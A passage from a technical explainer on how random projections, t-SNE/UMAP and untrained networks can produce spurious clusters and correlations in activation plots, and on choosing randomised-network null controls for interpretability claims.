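For a direction drawn uniformly at random, the distribution of the $n$ projected values then converges in probability to a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. This happens because a random direction gives each point a nearly Gaussian coordinate whose spread depends on the point's length, and these coordinates are almost independent for perpendicular points. The histogram therefore looks like a large sample from one Gaussian.

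If the lengths differ, a random projection usually gives a mixture of Gaussians with the same centre and different widths, as *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) describes. This mixture still has only one peak, so random projections rarely show clusters that don't exist. However, they also hide real ones. Two groups 20 standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions typically appear only about 0.3 standard deviations apart in a random direction (own arithmetic), which is why people search for directions that separate the groups.

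Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, worked out what the search can find in pure noise, for Gaussian data with independent coordinates of unit variance. Their result depends on the limit of $d/n$ as $n$ and $d$ both grow.

| Limit of $d/n$ | Projections of pure Gaussian noise |
|---|---|
| Infinite | Some projections can approximate any distribution |
| Positive and finite | Not every distribution is possible, but various non-Gaussian ones are |
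| Zero | All projections are asymptotically Gaussian |

Cui and Zhou restate the first case in symbols. If $d/n\to\infty$ and $G$ is any cumulative distribution function with mean 0, there is a sequence of unit-length directions for which

$$\sup_t\big|\hat G_n(t) - G(t)\big| \to 0,$$

where $\hat G_n(t)$ is the share of projected points that are at most $t$. $G$ could describe two narrow peaks, or five.

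The theorem concerns data without any clusters, so it is a reason to distrust clusters seen in a projection. Cui and Zhou read it more optimistically, as a guarantee that some projection will show the clusters if different types of cells really differ in their gene expression. But in their own experiment, on seven data sets of gene activity in blood cells, a search for non-Gaussian directions kept cells of the same type together less well than PCA did.

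PCA is less likely to show false clusters because it chooses directions by variance, which is a poor index for finding clusters. For independent Gaussian noise, rotating the list of $n$ points leaves the probability of the data unchanged. The scores on each component therefore behave like a random direction in $n$ dimensions, and the plot is a round blob (own derivation). The noise also gives no curve, because its successive points are unrelated, unlike those of a random walk.

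With enough dimensions, projections can reproduce chosen two-dimensional shapes as well as histograms. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) cites a finite-sample result by Pires and Branco. If $d \ge n-1$, any chosen arrangement of the $n$ points appears in some two-dimensional projection, up to an affine map (a shift, stretch or shear). Two hundred noise activations of width 4,096 therefore have a projection that looks like Dyer and Kording's dinosaur. This doesn't contradict Diaconis and Freedman's theorem, which is about most directions and so allows exceptions.

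*Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) derives a lower bound on how long it takes to find a clearly non-Gaussian projection by trying directions independently at random. This gives some reassurance about random guessing, but an optimiser searches for such directions systematically. For $n/d$ tending to a constant, Montanari and Zhou characterise a set of distributions, including non-Gaussian ones, that efficient iterative algorithms can obtain by projecting pure noise. In neuroscience, Dyer and Kording mention that jPCA, which searches for planes in which neural activity rotates, has found rotations even where none exist.

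Collecting more points is the best remedy when possible. A million activations of width 4,096 give about 244 points per dimension, close to the last row of the table. This comparison assumes that the points are independent, which tokens from the same text are not. Restricting the search also works. Bickel and colleagues show that projections involving only a few of the original variables remain asymptotically Gaussian, so a strange histogram from a couple of individual units is harder to dismiss than one from a mixture of thousands. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) examines another restriction, removing directions that are pure Gaussian noise under a model of the measurements. As with labels, the analyst can also search on half of the points and plot the other half.

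### How t-SNE and UMAP work

Many cluster plots of activations use t-SNE or UMAP. Both methods draw a dot for each data point and move the dots so that neighbours in the data become neighbours in the plot, rather than projecting the data onto fixed directions.

t-SNE first converts distances into affinities. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give the affinity of point $j$ to point $i$ as

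$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_j-x_i\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\|x_k-x_i\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The affinities of the other points to $i$ add up to 1. The algorithm chooses a width $\sigma_i$ for each point to match a given perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that each point should have. With a perplexity of 30, the affinities around each point are as spread out as if they were divided equally among 30 neighbours. Points in sparse regions therefore get larger widths than points in dense regions.

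The algorithm then averages the two directions, so that $P_{ij} = (P_{j|i}+P_{i|j})/2n$, and computes affinities $Q_{ij}$ between the dots on the page. These are proportional to $1/(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)$, which falls off more slowly with distance than the Gaussian does. Gradient descent moves the dots to reduce

$$\sum_{i\ne j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}.$$

A pair adds a lot to this sum if $P_{ij}$ is large and the dots lie far apart, but almost nothing if $P_{ij}$ is close to zero, wherever the dots are. Because the $Q_{ij}$ have to add up to 1, moving dots that aren't neighbours apart leaves more of that total for neighbours, which lowers the loss. Attraction therefore acts mainly between neighbours, while repulsion acts between all pairs.

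UMAP builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and weights the links according to the local spacing. It then lays out the graph so that linked dots attract and others repel. The setting n_neighbors works roughly like perplexity, and min_dist controls how tightly the dots may pack. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) attributes UMAP's tighter clusters to its stronger attraction.

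### How neighbour maps make islands

In noise, a few points will by chance be slightly nearer to one another than to the rest. At low perplexity, most of their affinity is with one another, so the map draws them together and opens a gap around them. A continuous path can also split into apparent clusters. If one step is longer than usual, the link between its two sides is weak, and repulsion pushes them apart. The path can also start out tangled in the map, and gradient descent may stop before it has untangled the pieces.

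In *Blessing of Dimensionality*, Morse published code for a demonstration in which UMAP split a 50-step random walk in two dimensions into separate groups, breaking up the sequence. The walk had crossed its own path, so points from different times were neighbours. In 100 dimensions, the walk's positions had room to stay apart, and UMAP drew a line. t-SNE gave similar results. UMAP drew independent Gaussian points as a blob, so these methods don't always produce clusters from noise, at least at default settings with 50 points.

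Morse also put two random walks into the same 100-dimensional space, and UMAP plotted them as two separate lines. If the walks had been training runs, the plot would have shown a cluster for each run, even though both moved at random.

Gaps in the plot don't reliably reflect gaps in the data. Bergam and colleagues attribute this to the affinities, which stay the same when a constant $C$ is added to every squared distance between different points. The constant multiplies each exponential in the formula for $P_{j|i}$ by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. A point with two neighbours at squared distances 1 and 4 therefore gets the same affinities as one with neighbours at squared distances 1,001 and 1,004.

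High-dimensional noise closely resembles the second case. For Gaussian noise in 4,096 dimensions, squared distances average 8,192 and vary by only about 2% (own arithmetic). t-SNE in effect discards the average distance that all pairs share and magnifies the small differences that remain.

Bergam and colleagues use this property to prove that one can infer almost nothing about the strength of clusters in the data from the clusters in a t-SNE plot. They measure strength with the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is near 1 for tight, distant groups and 0 for groups with no separation. For any data set with groups, and any fraction $\epsilon$ above zero, there is an impostor data set that has $\epsilon$ times the silhouette score but the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity.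 They built an impostor from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its plot was essentially indistinguishable from that of the original data.

Their other results concern instability. They changed the distances between 200 equidistant points by at most 1% and got strikingly different plots. They also added one point at the mean of a high-dimensional data set with two real clusters, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. In such high dimensions, the mean is much closer to every point than the points are to one another, so the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of every other point. t-SNE also cannot place one point far from all the rest, and in practice it often absorbed extreme outliers into the clusters.

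These are deliberately constructed worst cases. The impostor also preserves the order of the distances, so each point keeps the same nearest neighbours. Bergam and colleagues cite earlier theorems that guarantee t-SNE will separate clusters that are far enough apart in the data. So a cluster in the plot may well reflect a real pattern of neighbours, but its sharp edge is not evidence of a large separation in the data.

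### Repeated runs and noise with the same covariance

Both algorithms make random choices, so rerunning them is an obvious check. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) ran UMAP repeatedly with default settings on fibre-tract data. Points of one class appeared among those of another in one plot but not in a second. The paper also warns that nobody can generate every possible plot to find the cleanest, and that a plot without artifacts may not exist.

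One can also disturb the data slightly. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) resampled the points, added noise and duplicated outliers. In a data set on the worm *C. elegans*, a little noise changed the path-like shapes in the t-SNE projection. In another test, duplicating outliers changed the apparent clusters. t-SNE generally preserved neighbours better than UMAP, and UMAP's distances varied much more than t-SNE's from one resampling to the next.

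*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) instead compared UMAP plots made with different settings. The plots showed 260,000 tokens in context, each described by 16 measurements of a language model. Because a low n_neighbors can produce misleading clusters, the researchers used values from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that did not appear in every plot. This rule probably discards some real small clusters along with the false ones.

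The impostor data sets of Bergam and colleagues give the same plots as the originals at every perplexity, so a cluster can be stable across any number of reruns and still be exaggerated. The analyst should also measure the separation in the original space and compare it with a null baseline.

For unordered points, a good baseline is Gaussian data with the same covariance. It has the same variance in every direction and the same correlations between units, but no clusters. If $\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_n$ are the centred activations, one can draw a null point as

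$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\hat x_i,$$

with a fresh set of independent standard Gaussian numbers $g_i$ for each point. Its covariance is exactly the sample covariance of the activations (own derivation). The analyst draws $n$ such points, runs the same map and clustering algorithm on them, computes the silhouette score of the resulting groups in the original space, and repeats this often enough for a Monte Carlo p-value.

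Here too, it is best to have many more points than dimensions. With 200 noise points in 4,096 dimensions, the sample covariance has an effective dimension of only about 190 (own arithmetic), so the null points differ from the real ones even though the real ones are noise.

This baseline also guards against a circular argument. Suppose someone circles two islands in a UMAP plot, labels each point by its island, and trains a probe to predict the labels of held-out activations. High accuracy would not show that the islands are real clusters, because if one cuts a single Gaussian blob in half, a probe can also predict almost perfectly which half a new point falls in. The same steps applied to the matched Gaussian data would give similar accuracy.

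If the real activations score higher than the matched Gaussian data, they are not Gaussian, but they need not be clustered. They may lie on a curved sheet, or the activation vectors may vary widely in length. Real clusters can also come from the inputs rather than from training. Matched Gaussian data is the wrong baseline for snapshots of a training run, because the distribution of its scores on the first principal component has one peak, while a random walk's has two.

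de Bodt and colleagues, whose group includes one of UMAP's creators, defend such maps as tools for finding hypotheses, to be tested by other means. Their own maps have exposed batch effects, duplicated samples and clusters of retracted papers, all things that an analyst can confirm by going back to the records.

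## What structure do the activations of an untrained network already have?

An untrained network applies the same random weights to every input, so similar inputs get similar activations. If the data contain clusters, the activations can contain the same clusters before any training.

### One random layer

In this section, the similarity between two vectors $x$ and $y$ is the cosine of the angle between them, $\rho = x\cdot y/(\|x\|\|y\|)$. A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a matrix with one row of weights per unit, then applies a simple function to each entry of the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

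Without the ReLU, a wide random layer hardly changes the similarity $\rho$ between two inputs. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which also explains why projecting ResNet-50's weights onto 30,000 random directions left its principal components nearly unchanged. In a layer of 4,096 units, the typical error in $\rho$ is at most about 0.016 (own arithmetic), so pairs whose similarities differ by much more than that keep their similarity ranking.

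With the ReLU, the similarity changes in a predictable way. Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, give the map, which they credit to three earlier papers:

$$\rho \;\to\; \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)}{\pi}.$$

The value at $\rho = 0$ can be checked by hand. For two perpendicular inputs, a unit with random Gaussian weights computes two independent Gaussian numbers. If these have variance 1, each has a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ after the ReLU removes negative values. The average of their product is then $1/(2\pi)$ and the average square of each is $1/2$, so the ratio is $1/\pi$, or about 0.318. Unrelated inputs become similar because none of their activations can be negative.

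The slope of the map is $(\pi - \arccos\rho)/\pi$, which lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 only for identical inputs. A more similar pair of inputs therefore also has more similar activations, but every difference in similarity shrinks. The table shows the result of applying the map repeatedly, as in a network of wide random layers (own arithmetic).

| Input similarity | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 5 layers |
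|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.736 |
| 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.684 | 0.810 |
| 0.9 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.937 |

Clusters therefore remain, but all the points move closer together. Suppose that inputs of equal length form groups, with a similarity of 0.9 within a group and 0 between groups. The squared distance between inputs in different groups is 10 times that between inputs in the same group at the start, 7.5 times after one layer and 4.2 times after five. After a hundred layers, inputs from different groups have a similarity of about 0.996, and the ratio is about 1.2 (own calculation). Nachum and colleagues describe the limit as a collapse of all inputs of the same length to a single point.

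A PCA plot doesn't show most of this, because centring removes the part that all activations share and plotting software scales the axes to fit the remaining differences. After five random layers, the groups can still look much as they did in the data.

*Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features*, a 2021 tutorial, presents a related result as proof that a random ReLU layer preserves distances and angles. This is only loosely true, since the layer shrinks a right angle to about 71 degrees (my calculation).

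Convolutional layers contract natural images much less. Nachum and colleagues passed 200 random pairs of images from each of three collections through one untrained layer with 100 filters. The similarity after the layer was close to the similarity of the raw pixels. Gaussian noise images followed the map above.

A filter processes one small patch of the image at a time, so the map applies to each patch separately, and patches with greater vector length count for more. Natural images contain large areas of nearly uniform colour. In an idealised black-and-white image, two patches from such areas are either both white, with a similarity of 1 that the map leaves unchanged, or at least one is all zeros and contributes nothing, so contraction occurs only for patches on an edge. Nachum and colleagues prove that the similarity between images is nearly preserved in this model. If an untrained convolutional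 layer seems to sort images into groups, it therefore makes sense to check first whether the pixels already form those groups.

How much detail a layer retains also depends on its shape. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) tested how well a linear decoder could rebuild a convolutional layer's input patches from its output. In nine trained image networks, the decoder recovered nearly everything from layers with at least as many outputs as there were important directions in their input, at any depth. The difference between trained and random filters varied between architectures.

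### Tokens and vocabulary

A transformer first looks up each token in a table that gives every vocabulary entry its own vector, called an embedding. In an untrained network these vectors are random. In 768 dimensions, the width of the standard BERT model, two of them have a typical cosine similarity of only 0.04 (own arithmetic). But every occurrence of "film" gets the same vector, so a plot of the embeddings for a thousand consecutive words of text shows perfectly tight clusters, one per word.

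Many models then add a vector for the token's position. If the position vectors are also random and have the same length as the embeddings, two activations that share either a token or a position have a similarity of 0.5, while unrelated pairs stay near 0 (own arithmetic). An untrained network can therefore show clusters by token and by position at once. After one random ReLU layer, the similarity is 0.61 for pairs that share a token or a position and 0.32 for unrelated pairs.

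A probe can use the clusters to predict a token's part of speech, because it mostly needs to recognise the word ("the" is always an article). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that much of this information is already available to a linear probe in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The paper also tested this survival with trained embeddings from Pythia-160m, a small language model. A linear probe explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates of named places from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the embeddings passed through a full stack of random transformer blocks.

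Analysts often average the activations over a sentence or a whole text. Let $p_w$ be the share of tokens in one text that are the word $w$, and $q_w$ the share in another. If the embeddings $e_w$ are perpendicular and of length 1, the two averages have the inner product

$$\Big(\sum_w p_w e_w\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_w q_w e_w\Big) = \sum_w p_w q_w.$$

The averages then have the same geometry as the word counts (own derivation). Two reviews that each contain 20 different words and share five have a similarity of 0.25, and reviews that share none have a similarity of 0. French texts form one cluster and English texts another. Reviews of horror films separate from reviews of romantic comedies to the extent that they use different words. The embedding table alone is enough to create this arrangement, though random layers blur it.

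### Smooth curves from position

Some position vectors trace a smooth curve by design. In the original transformer, the vector for position $t$ has coordinates $\sin\omega t$ and $\cos\omega t$ for many frequencies $\omega$. Because $\sin\omega s\sin\omega t + \cos\omega s\cos\omega t = \cos\omega(s-t)$, the similarity of two positions depends only on how far apart they are. With the usual frequencies, the similarity is about 0.97 for neighbours, 0.68 at a distance of ten and 0.44 at a distance of a hundred (own arithmetic). PCA over positions turns these vectors into smooth waves. Learned position vectors start out random and give no curve before training.

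A language model can produce a smooth path even without position vectors. In attention, the model compares each position's query vector with the key vectors of all positions that position can attend to. In a causal model such as GPT, these are the position itself and the ones before it. The model turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the value vectors at those positions.

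With small random weights, the comparisons come out nearly equal. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, calculate that the numbers from which the attention weights are computed have a variance of only 0.0079 at GPT's usual initial settings. The attention weights are therefore typically within about 9% of one another (own arithmetic). The output at position $t$ is close to the plain average of the first $t$ value vectors:

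$$m_t = \frac{v_1 + \dots + v_t}{t}.$$

For different, unrelated tokens, treat the value vectors as perpendicular and of length 1. Positions $s$ and $t$ share the first $\min(s,t)$ of them, and each shared vector contributes $1/(st)$ to the inner product. So

$$m_s\cdot m_t = \frac{\min(s,t)}{st} = \frac{1}{\max(s,t)}, \qquad \|m_s - m_t\|^2 = \frac1s - \frac1t \quad (s<t).$$

The second equation is the same as for a random walk, except that the difference in $1/t$ replaces the time between the two positions. The running means therefore lie on the same spiral as a random walk, but they are unevenly spaced along it. The squared distance between the running means at the first and second tokens is half the squared distance between those at the first token and the end of a very long text (own derivation).

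PCA over the positions of a 512-token text then gives a smooth path, with 46%, 20% and 10% of the variance on the first three components. The scores are roughly cosines of the logarithm of position, and their amplitude shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$. The first few tokens are spread widely along the curve, while hundreds of later ones lie close together. The second component turns at about the fifteenth token (own calculation for many dimensions). The averaging alone is enough to produce this turn, so seeing it in a trained model would not by itself show that the model needs fifteen tokens to identify the kind of text.

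The full activation also contains the token's own embedding, because a residual connection adds the attention layer's input to its output. The embedding scatters the points around the path, but at Chi and colleagues' settings the running mean has a larger variance than the embedding up to about position 236 (own arithmetic).

The formula also gives the cosine similarity between positions $s$ and $t$ as $\sqrt{s/t}$ for $s<t$, so nearby positions are more similar than distant ones. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) measures this pattern by how often a position is more similar to the nearer of two earlier positions. This score would be 1 under the running-mean formula and about 0.5 for unrelated vectors. In an untrained six-layer model reading strings of up to 22 characters, it was 0.49 for the embeddings, 0.97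 after one layer and 0.99 after each later layer. Training the model to reverse digits lowered the score in the last layers to 0.83. The pattern disappeared when the initial weights were unusually large, which makes attention concentrate on a few tokens.

Chi and colleagues fed random vectors into an untrained, frozen model and trained a small non-linear probe on its activations to predict each vector's position among 512. The probe's average error was lower than the 128 positions that always guessing the middle would give, and it fell as the network got deeper. Chi and colleagues attribute the probe's success to the length of the attention output, whose variance falls as $1/t$. Zuo and colleagues argue that length alone is not enough, particularly in trained models, where it no longer falls steadily. The similarity $\sqrt{s/t}$ doesn't depend on length, so position would remain visible even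 if every vector were rescaled to the same length.

In BERT, each position attends to the entire text. If the attention weights are equal, every position gets the same average, so the attention outputs form a single point rather than a path.

### Repeated attention

If one round of equal attention can make every token's output identical, many rounds of unequal attention might do so gradually. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, the matrix of a text's activations, with one activation per row, approaches a matrix whose rows are all the same, which has rank 1.

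*Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) proved that the differences between tokens shrink very fast in a network made only of attention layers. As *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) restates it, the bound on these differences after $l$ layers contains a constant raised to the power $3^l$. If the constant were 0.9, that factor would be 0.73 after one layer, 0.06 after three and less than $10^{-11}$ after five (own arithmetic). The bound is useful only if the constant, which depends on the query and key weights, is below 1.

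The theorem leaves out the residual connections and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between attention steps. When the researchers removed the residual connections from BERT and two other language models, the differences between tokens vanished rapidly in both untrained and trained networks.

Real architectures can also collapse, but more slowly. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) studied this collapse at initialisation because it leaves the query and key weights with gradients too small for learning. It proposes multiplying each layer's contribution by a factor that shrinks with the depth of the network. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reports that Noci and colleagues observed nearly identical tokens after just 12 layers. It finds that a suitable initial scale, or dropout (randomly zeroing some activations), keeps the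 similarity between tokens below 1.

It is less clear whether such scaling prevents collapse or only delays it. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* takes the view that it only delays collapse in very deep networks. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found collapse in well-known untrained encoders. The collapse persisted with depth even when each token attended only to itself, so averaging can't be the cause in that case. The paper attributes it to repeated multiplication by random matrices, which makes a few directions increasingly dominant.

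A second group of theorems treats the layers as steps in time and the tokens as particles that attract one another, usually with the same weights at every layer. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) proved that the tokens gather at the corners of a polytope or on a few parallel planes, depending on the weights. Its model has one attention head (a single set of queries, keys and values), no feed-forward layers and no normalisation. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) included normalisation, which keeps the tokens on a sphere, and proved that they converge to a single cluster in several regimes. In its simulations, the tokens first spent a long time in a few clusters. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) develops this picture mathematically. Because real networks have a limited number of layers, the temporary clusters may be more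 relevant to them than the eventual convergence.

*Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) finds that activations collapse to one point when attention is broad and form separate clusters when it is sharper than a certain threshold. GPT's usual initial weights make attention very broad.

But an untrained network draws new random weights for each layer, and that changes the outcome. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) analysed a model with new random value matrices at every layer. They kept the queries and keys fixed, normalised each token to length 1, scaled the updates by $1/\sqrt L$ for $L$ layers, and omitted the feed-forward layers. For two tokens in the limit of infinitely many layers, they proved that in the long run the tokens either merge or end up at opposite points of the sphere. The sharpness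 of attention and the number of dimensions determine whether the tokens can end up at opposite points.

Their simulations also produced opposite groups with more than two tokens, although they have no proof for that case. On a PCA plot, these groups would appear as two tight clusters at the ends of the first component, even though the network is untrained.

These theorems all concern tokens within one text, but they also suggest what a plot of tokens from many texts would look like. In a network that has Chi and colleagues' initial settings but no causal mask, and that reads texts of 50 different tokens, each activation after the first attention step is the token's own embedding plus an average shared across its text. The shared part has nearly five times the variance of the embedding, so two different tokens from the same text have a similarity of about 0.8, while tokens from texts with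 no words in common have a similarity near 0 (own arithmetic). The plot would show one cluster per text. If the texts differ in topic, language or author, the clusters will seem to represent those differences.

*Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) finds that in a simplified model, tokens in a trained network still cluster at first but later move apart.

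### Three hundred film reviews

Several of these effects combine in the untrained BERT from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, where some PCA scores of the averaged activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at $p < 0.05$.

With 300 sentences, a correlation only has to exceed about 0.11 in absolute value to reach that level, and a correlation of 0.11 explains just over 1% of the variance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 12 layers and 10 components, there are 120 tests, and a correlation would have to exceed 0.20 to pass (own arithmetic). Chance correlations are rarely that large, so the correction removes most of these false findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, is less strict but would probably also leave nothing if all 120 correlations were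 due to chance.

The false findings also tend to appear in several consecutive layers. Residual connections carry much of each activation on to the next layer, so neighbouring layers can have similar components. If the third component happens to correlate with sentiment at layer 4, it may well do so at layers 3 and 5 too. All three correlations would largely come from the same coincidence, even though they look like replications.

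The paper describes the correlations as spurious, but chance is not the only possible explanation. In the same paper, a simple probe trained on the same untrained network predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than guessing, which overfitting can't explain. A sentence average approximately records which words occurred, and reviewers who disliked a film use words like "awful" more often. A probe can use this information even if no single component captures much of it.

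A correction for multiple tests therefore removes the component correlations partly because the sample is small. Suppose word choice gives one component a true correlation of 0.1 with sentiment. With 300 sentences, the measured correlation would usually fall below even the uncorrected threshold. With 3,000, the corrected threshold drops to about 0.06, so the correlation would usually pass (own arithmetic), even though the network is still untrained.

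Corrected p-values and held-out probes test whether the activations carry information about the label. The activations of an untrained network can carry this information, because the random layers pass it on from the input. A result can therefore be statistically sound and replicate on new reviews without being evidence that the network has learned anything about sentiment.

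## Which randomised network answers which question?

A pattern in a trained network is evidence of learning only if it is stronger than in a suitable randomised network, and which network is suitable depends on the claim. A network with all its weights reinitialised can test whether the pattern requires training, but not whether it comes from a particular layer or from the arrangement of the weights rather than their size.

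One early use of such controls was to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers of trained networks in turn and checked whether the maps changed. If a map looks the same after randomisation, it can't be showing what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that maps could still look plausible when the weights were random.

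Around the same time, other researchers began to compare probes on trained networks with probes on random embeddings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposed in 2025 to make this comparison a formal test that takes a family of randomised networks as the null hypothesis and gives a p-value. It lists several ways to define the family, including re-initialising all the weights, re-initialising single blocks, randomly rotating the activations, using partly trained checkpoints and shuffling the labels, and recommends that researchers report which one they used. Its experiments cover only re-initialising all the weights and randomising the blocks while keeping the trained embeddings.

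### Fresh weights in all or part of the network

A freshly initialised network has the same architecture, inputs and scale of starting weights as the trained network, but has learned nothing. Comparing the two tests whether a pattern depends on training.

An untrained network with the same architecture is a stricter baseline than chance. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested networks pretrained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One task was to distinguish normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia, on a score where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A probe on one pretrained network scored 0.570, above chance but below the 0.667 from the same architecture with random weights. On seizure detection the pretrained network scored higher, 0.793 to 0.691, but the random network's margin over guessing was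 about two thirds as large (own arithmetic).

"Random weights" can also mean several things. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), in which the language model Claude tries to work out what a network does from its weights, uses untrained networks as a control. One experiment includes both the software's default initialisation and the one used for training, which has orthogonal weight matrices and zero biases. The second is the better null for a claim about training, because training started from it.

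Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising all the later blocks tests whether the trained blocks add anything. But random blocks also blur their input, as the place-name test in the previous section showed, so a network whose trained blocks passed their input through unchanged would still beat this null at the last layer. The embeddings themselves should therefore serve as a second baseline.

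Re-initialising a single block tests whether that block contributes to the pattern. The result is hard to interpret in later layers, which now receive activations unlike those in training, so a pattern may vanish there simply because the network has broken down. The test can also miss a block that does contribute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network in which two internal units each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is. Switching off either unit alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

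### Shuffled weights

Shuffling the entries within each weight matrix changes their arrangement but preserves each layer's average weight, spread and any unusually large weights. A shuffled-weight network therefore tests whether a pattern depends on how the weights are arranged, and not only on their distribution.

The shuffled network is a poor null for the claim that a layer has learned particular directions, because shuffling also changes how many directions the layer uses. Suppose every row of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix is the same list of 500 ones and 500 minus ones, with all signs reversed in half of the rows. This matrix responds to only one direction of its input, and all its outputs lie on one line. After a shuffle, it responds to about a thousand directions with broadly similar strength. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the first principal component of the outputs explains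 100% of the variance before the shuffle and about 0.4% after it (own arithmetic).

Researchers restrict the shuffle to keep more of the network's structure. *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (2026) studies networks wired according to maps of real brains, and permutes weights only among existing connections, which preserves the wiring diagram. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) permuted the weights of partly trained image networks across the whole network, within layers and within single filters. If the shuffle did no harm, the weights at that stage might be no more than random draws from a suitable distribution. Another version exchanged only weights of the same sign, and showed that the signs account for part of the benefit of the first 2,000 training steps.

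*Discovering Invariances in Healthcare Neural Networks* (2019) followed Adebayo and colleagues more closely. It tested its measure of which input changes a network ignores by shuffling a nine-layer convolutional network one layer at a time, five times per layer, and found that the measure responded. It used this separate, less accurate network because shuffling might have destabilised the recurrent networks and transformers that the paper was about.

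It is unclear how common weight shuffling is. Its uses are scattered across different fields, and the list of nulls in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not include it.

A shuffle can also destroy too much to be informative. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tests whether a language model that describes networks from their weights traces the computation. On shuffled weights, the language model was less confident but still reported seeing natural images. The paper calls this weaker evidence, because the shuffle destroys the structure that any reader of the weights would need. Reordering the output labels was a better test because it leaves that structure intact. The language model kept to the usual CIFAR-10 label order and misidentified all nine class pairs it interpreted, though this was a single run.

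### Singular values and singular vectors

Any weight matrix can be written as $W = U\Sigma V^T$. The layer measures its input along the perpendicular directions in $V$, multiplies each measurement by a gain from $\Sigma$, and writes the results along the perpendicular directions in $U$. The gains are the singular values and the directions are the singular vectors. Two controls separate them:

$$W = U_{\text{rand}}\,\Sigma_{\text{trained}}\,V_{\text{rand}}^T \qquad\text{and}\qquad W = U_{\text{trained}}\,\Sigma_{\text{rand}}\,V_{\text{trained}}^T.$$

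The left network keeps the trained gains and randomises the directions, so it tests whether the learned directions matter. The right network keeps the trained directions and randomises the gains, so it tests whether the learned gains matter.

The distinction matters for PCA. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, with variance 1, the covariance of the layer's outputs is $WW^T = U\Sigma^2U^T$, and component $k$ explains

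$$\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

of the variance, where $\sigma_k$ is the $k$th singular value (own derivation). The directions don't appear in this formula. A trained layer with one very large gain would look strikingly low-dimensional next to a fresh draw, but any matrix with the same gains would look just as low-dimensional, whatever directions it used. Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and then it also matters whether the large gains fall on the directions in which the inputs vary. A null that keeps the gains can isolate that effect.

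### Checkpoints, labels and inputs

A partly trained checkpoint keeps everything the network has learned so far, so it can show when a pattern appears. The checkpoint from step 0 is a particularly good untrained baseline because each of its units can be compared directly with the trained unit it became. Consecutive checkpoints from one run are similar, so twenty of them are not twenty independent null draws, and a p-value would need separate runs.

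Shuffling labels can mean two different things. If the analyst shuffles them after training, the network and its activations stay the same, and only the link between activations and labels is lost. This tests whether a probe does better on the real labels than on shuffled ones. The points in a PCA plot stay in place, and only their colours change.

In Zare, a linear probe on each of five pretrained networks could tell perfectly which of two collections a brain recording came from. With shuffled labels the score fell to about 0.5, so the signal was real. It could still reflect the equipment, the preprocessing or the choice of patients, and label shuffling can't distinguish between them.

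The alternative is to train a network on shuffled labels. This keeps the architecture, optimiser and inputs but removes the real task, so it tests whether a pattern comes from learning the task or from training on anything at all. The runs with real and shuffled labels should otherwise match. Zare compared further training of one network on correct and on scrambled labels, but the runs also differed in other settings, so the comparison is only descriptive.

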